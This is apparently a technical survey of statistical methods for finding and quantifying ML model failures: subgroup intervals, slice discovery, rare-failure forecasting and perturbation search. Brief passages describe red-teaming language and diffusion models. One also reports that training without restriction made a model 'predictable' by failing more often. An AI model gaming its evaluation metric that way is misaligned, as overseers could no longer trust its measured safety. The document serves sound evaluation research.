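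Intervals for real patient groups can be too wide to be useful. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the interval for one heart ultrasound model's accuracy, averaged over the possible diagnoses, was 21.1 percentage points wide for white patients. For other groups it was between 66.6 and 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible accuracy.

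Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model performs equally well in 20 groups and testers run an independent test for each at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of flagging at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%. Bissoto and colleagues applied it when they compared each group of X-rays with all the others. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which relaxes the level after each significant result. It gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real differences. Roy and colleagues instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, which suits a first screening where a follow-up check requires few resources.

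Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps between groups harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, a test needs about 690 cases from each group. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, it needs about 1,300. In a comparison of two types of clinical model, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) calculated a minimum size for 156 patient groups, and only 57 of them were large enough. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore only mean that a group was too small for the test to detect one.

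For a safety decision, it is better to require evidence that each group's error rate is below its maximum, because a lack of data then counts against the system. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that separate 95% limits do not give 95% confidence that all of them hold at once. A provider that wants to publish limits for 20 groups as a joint guarantee needs a Bonferroni correction, which doubles the number of error-free cases needed to support a 1% limit, from about 300 to 600 per group. If the system is released only when every group passes, the correction is not needed to limit the risk of releasing a system that is unsafe for some group, because a group whose error rate is above its maximum has at most a 5% chance of passing.

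The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups, four scanner types and six hospitals give 1,200 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 would contain about eight cases of each on average. The total rises to 3,779 if groups defined by only some of these attributes are included. Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. They also warn against choosing groups to test after seeing the results, since the groups that look worst may do so by chance. A minimum size removes noisy results, but the provider should then list the excluded groups as untested.

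### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Supporting a claim that a model fails at most once in a million cases takes three million test cases without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a much smaller test to forecast the worst cases that will occur when the model is in use. The method needs a risk score for how close the model came to failing on each input. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the paper uses the probability p that it gives a harmful one, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For an X-ray model, p could be the probability it assigns to "normal" for an image of a collapsed lung.

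The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p for each test input and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of m inputs, estimate the share S of all inputs that reach the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share: log S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n inputs, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
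5. Convert this score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the line gives a score of −1.5 (a 1.1% probability of failure) for the top 1 in 100 and −1 (6.6%) for the top 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds 0.5 to the worst input's score, so the worst of 100,000 inputs should have a score of about 0, or a failure probability of about 37%.

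The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually high or low values. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls almost linearly as the threshold rises.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Their straight-line method came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The straight-line method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Because its forecast depends on only ten scores and has no confidence limit, it cannot replace the 3/n bound where enough cases are available.

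*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the observed scores more directly. If a share F of test questions scores below a chosen level, the chance that at least one of n new questions scores above it is 1 − Fⁿ. The estimates were reliable in the paper's experiment, but it had only about twice as many new questions as test questions.

The straight-line forecast fails if the highest scores in use do not continue the line from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this can happen because the line bends or the test lacks a rare type of input. If one X-ray in 10,000 comes from a faulty detector, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, while 100,000 X-rays in use will contain about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary images, and the forecast may be far too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic,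 the forecast was too low for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shifts and checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the large one, and train the model to reduce the squared error of this forecast. Since a model could also become more predictable by failing more often, their main method blocks any training signal that would raise a risk score. In a run without this restriction and with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

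In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, the main method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training the model directly to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards. In a simulated grid with traps, the main method did no better than ordinary training for performance, with factors of 14 and 15 respectively. Correcting the forecasts as well raised these factors to 52 and 26.

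The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The method needs a large training set that includes the rare types of input, so it cannot be expected to correct for a failure region that is missing from the training data too. It also needs access to the model's parameters, which a hospital or school that buys a finished product usually lacks.

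### What the draft international standard asks for

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025) covers statistical tests of how well neural networks maintain their performance under changed or unusual conditions. The draft is dated 8 December 2025, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as under development.

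An organisation that follows the draft must define the conditions in which it intends the model to work and the disturbances it should withstand, such as sensor noise or poor lighting. It must set and justify thresholds before the test, and evaluate the model in each part of the intended conditions against that part's own threshold. If it divides the test data into regions, it must justify the division so that a convenient grouping does not skew the result.

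The organisation must test each disturbance separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. It decides which ones are meaningful, so a careless choice could leave out blurred images from an old scanner, for example. It must also document how it selected, generated or altered the test data. Once the model is in use, the organisation must collect representative data and check them against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

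The draft gives no numerical thresholds or sample sizes. For tests that count failures, it compares the measured failure rate with the threshold and doesn't require an upper confidence limit. With a 1% threshold, a model with no failures in 30 cases would pass just like one with none in 300, although the upper confidence limit after 30 cases is 9.5%. Providers can avoid this problem by requiring the upper confidence limit, rather than the measured rate, to be below the threshold.

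## Finding unknown failure regions in labelled data

Testers can compare a model's performance across groups only if those groups are recorded. A hospital may record sex and scanner type, for example, but not the subtypes of a disease. To find a weakness on an unrecorded subtype, testers need cases labelled with the correct answer, the model's answers and a way to sort the errors.

### Hidden stratification

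Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It means that a labelled class contains unrecognised subtypes, and a model may do much worse on one of them than on the class as a whole. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance and in how dangerous they are.

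Their most serious example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, commonly with a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the cases that a chest X-ray network had missed, noticed that many showed no drain, and labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

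A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. The test set contained only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for sensitivity to them is wide, from about 76% to 96%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subtypes. Specialists can list and label them in advance, but this takes a lot of time and misses any subtype that nobody thinks of. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare subtype. An algorithm can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, a simple clustering algorithm produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of images showed a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. On X-rays of arms and hands,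 it failed to separate the known subtypes, although the network's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease.

### Slice discovery step by step

Researchers call the algorithmic approach slice discovery. Most methods follow some version of these steps:

1. Represent each case as a vector, or embedding, so that similar cases have vectors that lie close together.
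2. Group cases that are close together and on which the model makes the same kind of error.
3. Rank the groups, for example by error rate.
4. Describe in words what the cases in each group have in common.
5. Check on fresh data whether the model really does worse on cases that fit the description.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented an early algorithm for the first four steps. Domino takes its vectors from networks that learn from pairs of images and texts, and that place an image near the words that describe it. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. The fitting procedure adjusts the groups to maximise

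ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the vector of case i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and Sⱼ the j-th group. Each group has its own size, location and spread among the vectors, and mix of labels and predictions. The setting γ determines how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

Suppose two groups of X-rays look alike, and 90% of the images in each show a collapsed lung. The model labels 90% of the first group positive but only 20% of the second. For an image of a collapsed lung that the model missed, the product of the label and prediction terms is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first group and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the second. Raising these products to the power γ gives a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of the second group when γ = 1, and about a billion to 1 when γ = 10. At γ = 10, the image would have to look very different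 from the second group to be assigned to another one.

To describe a group, Domino first subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's own average vector. For a group of collapsed lungs, this removes what all collapsed lungs share and leaves what is unusual about the group. Domino then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a planted slice, a weak group they had deliberately created. To plant a slice, they made a subtype rare in training, tied the label to an irrelevant feature, or gave one subtype wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings,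 depending on the type of weakness.

The main score was precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that belong to the planted slice. On photographs, this score was nearly 15 percentage points lower with vectors from the classifier under test than with vectors from a separate network. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from an irrelevant feature, probably because a classifier that relies on such a feature also encodes it.

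Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that a network's vectors can also lack traces of the scanner, because training makes the network discard differences irrelevant to the diagnosis. They instead group X-rays by frequency spectrum, which measures how much of an image is coarse shapes and how much is fine detail and noise. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and share of positive cases, sometimes nearly twice as much. The comparison with random groups is needed because small groups always differ somewhat by chance. Visible features and patient characteristics did not readily explain the differences, so staff could not recognise a weak group by eye. Software could still compute the spectrum of each new image and send those that fall in weak groups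 to a radiologist.

### Grouping errors by concept

Domino's descriptions come from a separate network, so they may have little to do with the reason for the error. CB-SLICE (Konforti et al.) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named features, or concepts, such as "asymmetry" or "dark skin", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

CB-SLICE takes each misclassified case, sets one concept at a time to present or absent, and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring groups that share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. It explains each group by the concepts that most affect whether a case belongs to it. It ranks groups higher if their members receive the same wrong answer and lie close together, and lower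 if they are very small.

The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on models that learned concepts and answers together. The first number in each cell is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered group that belongs to the planted slice.

| Dataset | Planted weak groups | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.24 |
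| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of digits with an unusual colour or few examples | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.02 |

The concepts can also correct an explanation that seems obvious. In Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model misclassified because of size and background together. The model had wrongly classified these birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background was the expected cause of error, but the model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

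The method needs concept labels and a concept bottleneck model, so a hospital cannot apply it directly to an ordinary network it has bought. The method also groups only errors, so if it finds ten misclassified medium-sized birds, someone still has to check how many similar birds the model classified correctly.

### Adding reports and metadata

Hospitals often have a radiologist's report and technical metadata for each image. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, added the reports and metadata to Domino's vectors. They planted three weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers: a misleading link between pneumothorax labels and medical devices, a shortage of side views showing enlarged hearts, and wrong labels on 30% of the frontal images with a finding. They repeated each test 100 times on 300 images, 20% of which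 came from the weak group. The table shows the average precision-at-10.

| Information used for grouping | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping, all errors together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

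Metadata alone did best on the rare side view, but the metadata already included the view to be found. With wrong labels, metadata alone produced no valid group in more than half of the runs. Adding every source did not reliably help. A tester who does not know the type of weakness in advance would do better to run several combinations of sources than to rely on one.

Liu and colleagues describe a group by the words that appear more often in the texts of its misclassified cases than in those of correctly classified cases of the same class. For the planted device weakness, these words included "tube" and "line". For the wrongly labelled frontal images, the word was "portable". Portable machines usually take frontal images, a connection that a radiologist would understand but a software developer might not.

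When an X-ray collection has no reports, *LADDER* (2024) uses a language model to write one for each correctly classified image. It looks for attributes mentioned in these reports and, as *CASPER* (2026) explains, treats images that lack such an attribute as a candidate weak group. An error in a generated report could therefore produce a misleading candidate.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate attributes such as age band, camera type and focus from the image when metadata is missing. They calibrate these estimates on a small set of cases with known attributes. Testers can then compare error rates across the estimated groups, but only for the attributes the method estimates. Using the groups to retrain models had mixed results. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.9% to 79.0% with one training method on retinal photographs, but fell from 77.7% to 74.5% with another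 on chest X-rays.

### Proposing weaknesses and testing them

An object detector must locate and name the objects in an image, and its errors often depend on what is around an object. For example, a detector may find most bicycles but miss those partly hidden behind a person. Separate tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden" do not record that a person is hiding the bicycle.

GH-ESD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead starts from sentences that describe possible weaknesses. A language model lists conditions likely to cause errors, and adds others from descriptions of the images. A second model, which processes both images and text, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each sentence. GH-ESD accepts that a sentence describes a weakness if the error rate rises with this score. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

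The test is fairly lenient. It sorts the objects by score, fits a line within a sliding window and uses the steepest slope, which can be high by chance because it is picked from many. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a correction for multiple testing. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) was nearly the same, at 0.78 instead of 0.77.

The comparison used errors made by four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three specialists defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection failures, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which combines tags. GH-ESD proposed 102 weaknesses, and 74% of them were related to a failure on the specialists' list. HiBug2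 proposed 3,666, and 36% were related to a listed failure. GH-ESD's shorter list matters more in practice than its higher score, because someone has to review every proposal.

Sentences drawn from the language model's general knowledge alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for sentences drawn from the images. General knowledge may be less useful for a specialised exam or a new scanner, because few people have written about the difficulties of either.

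### Asking an annotator about selected cases

If a reviewer has already noticed a few similar errors, software can help find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. A small classifier uses the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 to estimate which comments belong to the same group as the known errors. An annotator then checks the comments with the least certain estimates, the classifier learns from the answers, and the process repeats.

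For comments labelled "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers, or 2% of the 12,504 available. Another version needed 1,000 answers to reach 83.0%. Comments about women or Christians were easier to find because they share characteristic words, while even 1,000 answers barely made "sad" comments easier to find. Accuracy is a weak measure for this task because a classifier that always answered "no" would also score highly for a rare group.

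An exam board could use the same approach after an examiner noticed that a model marked down several essays written as dialogues. The approach depends on someone noticing the pattern first. The experiment took its groups from existing human labels, so it measured how quickly software can complete a known group and did not test whether software can discover a new one.

### Why planted slices can flatter a method

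Researchers plant weaknesses because real data do not come with a list of the model's failures. The resulting scores can be too favourable for several reasons. Planted groups are usually simple to define and often large, like the 20% of test images in Liu and colleagues' work. Each planted group also counts as found if any discovered group matches it, and precision-at-10 does not penalise the false groups that a tester would have to review. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the detectors' predictions outside the 42 known failures with correct answers, which made scoring cleaner but removed the ordinary scattered errors that make real weaknesses hard to find.

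Ten typical cases can also misrepresent a group of hundreds. On an ordinary network for Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues measured a precision-at-10 of 0.53 for Domino, but only 5% of the whole group it found belonged to the planted slice. Precision-at-10 is also hard to compare between papers. Zhang and colleagues list 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. The data may explain part of the gap, because Konforti and colleagues did not use the official validation set, in which birds and backgrounds are unrelated.

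Planted slices can also make a method look worse than it is, because a trained model may have other weaknesses, and finding one of those is not counted as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated predictions, with random errors outside the planted slice.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, added artificial hospital tags and bright lines to chest X-rays. Their simplified version of Domino recovered the resulting groups without any information about either mark. On real photographs of skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Groups based on recorded features, such as a lesion's colour and area, did not expose this weakness.

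Groups discovered in real data still need careful interpretation. In the 2026 study of enlarged hearts by Bissoto and colleagues, the network classified nearly every image in the worst group as positive. The algorithm had used the network's predictions to form the groups, so it could easily group positive predictions together. The network automatically has high sensitivity and low specificity on such a group. The overall results imply that about 58% of the network's positive predictions were correct, so the network was no less accurate on this group than on its positive predictions in general.

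In a more informative group, associated with men with a high body mass index, the network detected only 10% of enlarged hearts (interval roughly 0 to 20%), compared with 47% overall. Its specificity was about the same as elsewhere.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A discovered group is useful only if people interpret it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the network did badly. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of errors.

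The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among those checked, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

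How well a description matched the images shown barely predicted whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Slice discovery selects errors, so it can group the few failures from a category that the network usually gets right. If a network misses 10 of 100 trains in snow, a discovered group might contain only those ten, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that snow is the problem.

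The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Radiologists or examiners might do better with material they know, but this study cannot show that. Several people should describe each group independently, and testers should check every plausible description.

### When to accept a slice as real

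The following procedure guards against groups that look weak only by chance or because of how the algorithm selected them.

1. Split the labelled cases into a discovery set and a confirmation set before the search, with all images of one patient in the same set.
2. Turn each description into a rule that someone can apply without seeing the model's answers. Apply it to every case in the confirmation set, including those the model got right.
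3. Set a minimum number of cases that can show the error.
4. Choose in advance how much worse the model must be on the group, and correct the interval for the number of groups under test.
5. Look for a cause that someone can act on.

Suppose a search produces 12 candidate groups, one of them portable X-rays of patients with a pacemaker. The model misses 12% of diseased patients elsewhere, and the testers decided in advance to count a group as weak only if its miss rate is above 17%. In the confirmation set, the model misses 45 of the 150 diseased patients in this group, or 30%. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 groups, the confidence interval runs from about 21% to 41%. All of it is above 17%, so the testers conclude that the group is weak. If the model had missed 9 of 30, also 30%, the interval would start at about 13%, and the testers would need more cases to decide.

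Bissoto and colleagues similarly split their data, forming groups on one set of images and measuring performance on another. They linked a recorded attribute to a group only if the association was statistically significant and reasonably strong, because tiny differences become significant in large datasets.

The right response to a failure region depends on its cause. If the cause is an attribute medically related to the disease, such as age, Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model for that group. If the way the image was taken distorts the heart's apparent size, a second image may help. If the model relies on an irrelevant object, developers can retrain it. Bissoto and colleagues retrained their network to do better on a group with many pacemakers. Its average of sensitivity and specificity on 200 images with known pacemaker status rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

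Attributes often occur together, so the one most visibly linked to errors may not be their cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, made missed abnormalities on mammograms more likely, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Race and density had no significant association with misses.

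Some confirmed groups have no known cause. In one group of chest X-rays, the network found only 22% of enlarged hearts, and none of the recorded attributes was strongly associated with the group. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a specialist look for a shared, unrecorded feature. Meanwhile, the algorithm can assign new images to the group, and the hospital can have a doctor read them. For groups with a known definition, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking them in the test data, so that later versions of the model are tested on them too.

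### Regions missing from the labelled data

No grouping method can find a failure on cases that the labelled data do not contain. If a hospital has no labelled images from a new scanner, its discovery set has no errors from that scanner to group. A few cases may not be enough either, because the method may put them in a larger group on which the model does well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *GH-ESD* that statistical analysis may miss failures that are rare in the data. A language model can suggest a missing condition, but nobody can test the suggestion without examples.

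Wrong labels hide failures, because a case counts as correct when the label and the model share the same error. Specialists can find such errors only by relabelling a sample that includes cases the model appeared to get right. To find failures under conditions missing from the data, testers have to collect new cases or alter existing ones to imitate those conditions.

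## Searching for failures by altering the inputs

A hospital with no X-rays of patients who moved during the exposure can imitate them by blurring the X-rays it has. Mild blur doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so testers already know it for each altered image. They can make thousands of cases this way, including combinations that rarely occur in collected data, such as blur on a dark image.

### What to alter and how far

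The intended use determines which alterations make sense. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers of aviation software list every external condition the system may meet and how often they expect each one. For a passport gate, the list might include dim light, glare on glasses and a turned head. The search will miss any weakness to a condition that is not on the list.

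An alteration goes too far when it changes the correct answer or when a person can no longer tell what the answer is. For example, heavy blur can hide a hairline fracture so completely that no radiologist would find it. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied models that answer typed questions about photographs. It added typing errors to the questions but never changed negations, numbers or question words. Two annotators checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning.

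Images are harder to check automatically. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) used a standard measure of image realism to exclude implausible alterations, but a recognisable image and an unrecognisable one could get the same score. A provider of X-ray software should therefore ask radiologists to read a sample of the most strongly altered images without seeing the originals.

Testers also need a way to choose which inputs to try next. Random choice wastes many tests if failures are rare, while a guided search selects new inputs based on the results so far.

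### Reinforcement learning as a search method

Sagar and colleagues guide the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For image classifiers, the method has five steps:

1. **Define the actions.** Testers choose the properties to alter, which the paper calls concepts. Here they are rotation, darkness and colour saturation. Five levels of each give 125 combinations, and each combination is one action.
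2. **Try an action.** The program takes an image from a dataset, alters it and runs the classifier on the result.
3. **Calculate the reward.** A correct answer earns −1. A wrong answer to which the classifier gives probability s earns about K × ln(s / (1 − s)), where K is a constant.
4. **Learn from the reward.** A neural network learns to predict the total reward of each action for each image. At first the program chooses actions at random, and later it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward more often.
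5. **Search broadly, then locally.** In the broad phase, the program can jump to any combination. Testers then pick an area to examine, and the program moves through it in small steps. Each step costs some reward, so the program learns the shortest route from a correct answer to a wrong one.

The reward is higher for confident errors. With K = 1, a wrong answer at 99% confidence receives 4.6, while one at 20% receives −1.4, which is less than a correct answer receives. The search is therefore suited to finding silent failures but may miss low-confidence errors, many of which a check on the confidence score could catch.

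The result is a map that divides the combinations into regions where the model fails, regions where it works, and regions the program has rarely or never tested. Without the third kind, testers could mistake an unexplored region for a safe one. They can look at examples of failures at any point on the map and decide which ones to repair. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails equally often in snow and in rain. If the car will drive only in a tropical city, its developers can ignore the failures in snow.

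### What the search found, and what repair did

Sagar and colleagues compared their method with five simpler searches on six models.

| Model | Task | Failures found by reinforcement learning | Failures found by the other searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | 499 | 33 to 44 |
| ResNet | Classifying images | 153 | 18 to 22 |
| EfficientNet | Classifying images | 109 | 11 to 22 |
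| BART | Summarising text | 109 | 28 to 42 |
| T5 | Summarising text | 83 | 27 to 35 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images | 85 | 18 to 31 |

Reinforcement learning took up to twice as long for the same number of steps, but this does not explain gaps of this size. The weakness of the other searches explains more, since none of them learned which alterations caused the failures. One chose inputs at random, three returned more often to inputs that had already produced failures, and one stayed with an input until five tries in a row produced no failure. The comparison shows that learning which alterations cause failures helps, but a simple running tally for each of the 125 alterations might have done nearly as well. Sagar and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for searching with few trials, and found that it tended to get stuck in one area.

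The 499 failures that reinforcement learning found in AlexNet were concentrated on fewer alterations than those found by the other searches, so many of them may share a cause rather than reflect different weaknesses.

Sagar and colleagues then retrained the last layer of each image classifier to correct the alteration that caused the most trouble. A new search found fewer failures, though the reduction was smallest for EfficientNet, the most accurate of the three. Other alterations now caused the most failures. The same happened with text. BART's main weakness changed from deleted words to repeated words, and T5's from repeated words to missing punctuation. With Stable Diffusion, retraining lowered the ratio of men to women in the generated images from 1.65 to 1.16, and the worst results were now for scientists in corporate offices instead of artists in research centres.

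A repair that moves a failure to new conditions can still be worthwhile if those conditions are rarer or the errors are less harmful. To find out, testers have to repeat the whole search after each repair, because testing only the repaired condition would show only the improvement.

A single search may also miss weaknesses that another would find. In a follow-up on image generation, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) found that three reinforcement learning algorithms explored different failures. They also shortened the search by first dropping actions with a below-average reward, but this could remove an alteration that causes failures only in one particular combination.

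### From failures found to failures in use

The share of tests that fail during a search depends on how the search works. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a program to ask a model difficult questions about 1,000 everyday photographs. Before training, 32% of its valid questions produced a wrong answer. After training with a reward for wrong answers and a penalty for invalid questions, 67% did, but the program kept reusing a few types of question, such as "How many". Adding a reward for variety lowered the share to 48% and raised the number of skills tested from 108 to 126. The tested model was the same each time, so none of these figures is its failure rate in ordinary use.

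Testers can recover that rate if they know how often each condition occurs in use. The method is called importance weighting or importance sampling. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use a version of it to estimate how often autonomous systems fail. The estimate from N tests is

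P = (1/N) × Σᵢ fᵢ × p(cᵢ) / q(cᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it did not, p(cᵢ) is the share of real use in which the test's condition cᵢ occurs, and q(cᵢ) is the share of the search's tests that had that condition. A failure counts for less if its condition was more common in the search than it is in real use.

Suppose a search runs 1,000 tests on a face-matching gate and concentrates on difficult lighting.

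| Condition | Share in use | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 90% | 100 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Dim light | 9% | 300 | 15 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Dim light with glare | 1% | 600 | 240 | 0.0167 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 256 | | 17.5 |

The raw failure rate is 25.6%, but the estimated rate in use is 1.75%. More than half of this estimate comes from a single failure in normal light. With no such failures the estimate would have been 0.85%, and with two, 2.65%. A search that mostly tests rare conditions therefore gives little information about overall frequency, even after weighting.

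*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* limits these large weights by drawing some of the tests from the real distribution. If 10% of the tests come from it, no weight can exceed 10. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that the search must also be able to reach every condition under which the model fails.

The images within each condition must also be a random sample of those that occur in use. If a search program has learned which faces are hardest in dim light, the images it picks won't be a random sample. Testers can instead use the search to find the difficult conditions and then draw a new random sample from each. The hardest part may be finding out how common each condition is in use. A hospital can count its portable X-rays, but it probably has no record of how many were blurred to a given degree.

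### Testing combinations

Three alterations with six levels each, including "none", give 6³ = 216 combinations, and a fourth raises the number to 1,296. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of levels instead of every combination. For blur, darkness and tilt, this takes only 36 tests. Each test uses a different pairing of blur and darkness levels, and the tilt levels are assigned so that each one appears with every blur level and every darkness level.

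If all 36 tests pass, the model has handled each pair of levels at least once. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* criticises such criteria for ignoring the statistical nature of AI. A model that handles one blurred, dark image may still fail on the next.

Wan and Wang measured how many failures are missed when alterations are tested only one at a time. They tested 1,500 questions, each with 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and all 400 combinations of the two. Among the questions on which two Qwen models passed every separate alteration, the models failed at least one combination for 26% to 29%. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average would have hidden the problem. In one case, the model still gave the correct answer, "black", after either a slight blur or a few misread letters, but answered "brown" when both were applied.

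Testing only the strongest alterations missed some failures. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at another setting. With 25 tests per question, sets designed to cover every pair found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, and starting with the strongest combinations found 65% to 68%. Following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. A provider should therefore keep detailed results from old models to help decide which combinations to try first on a new one.

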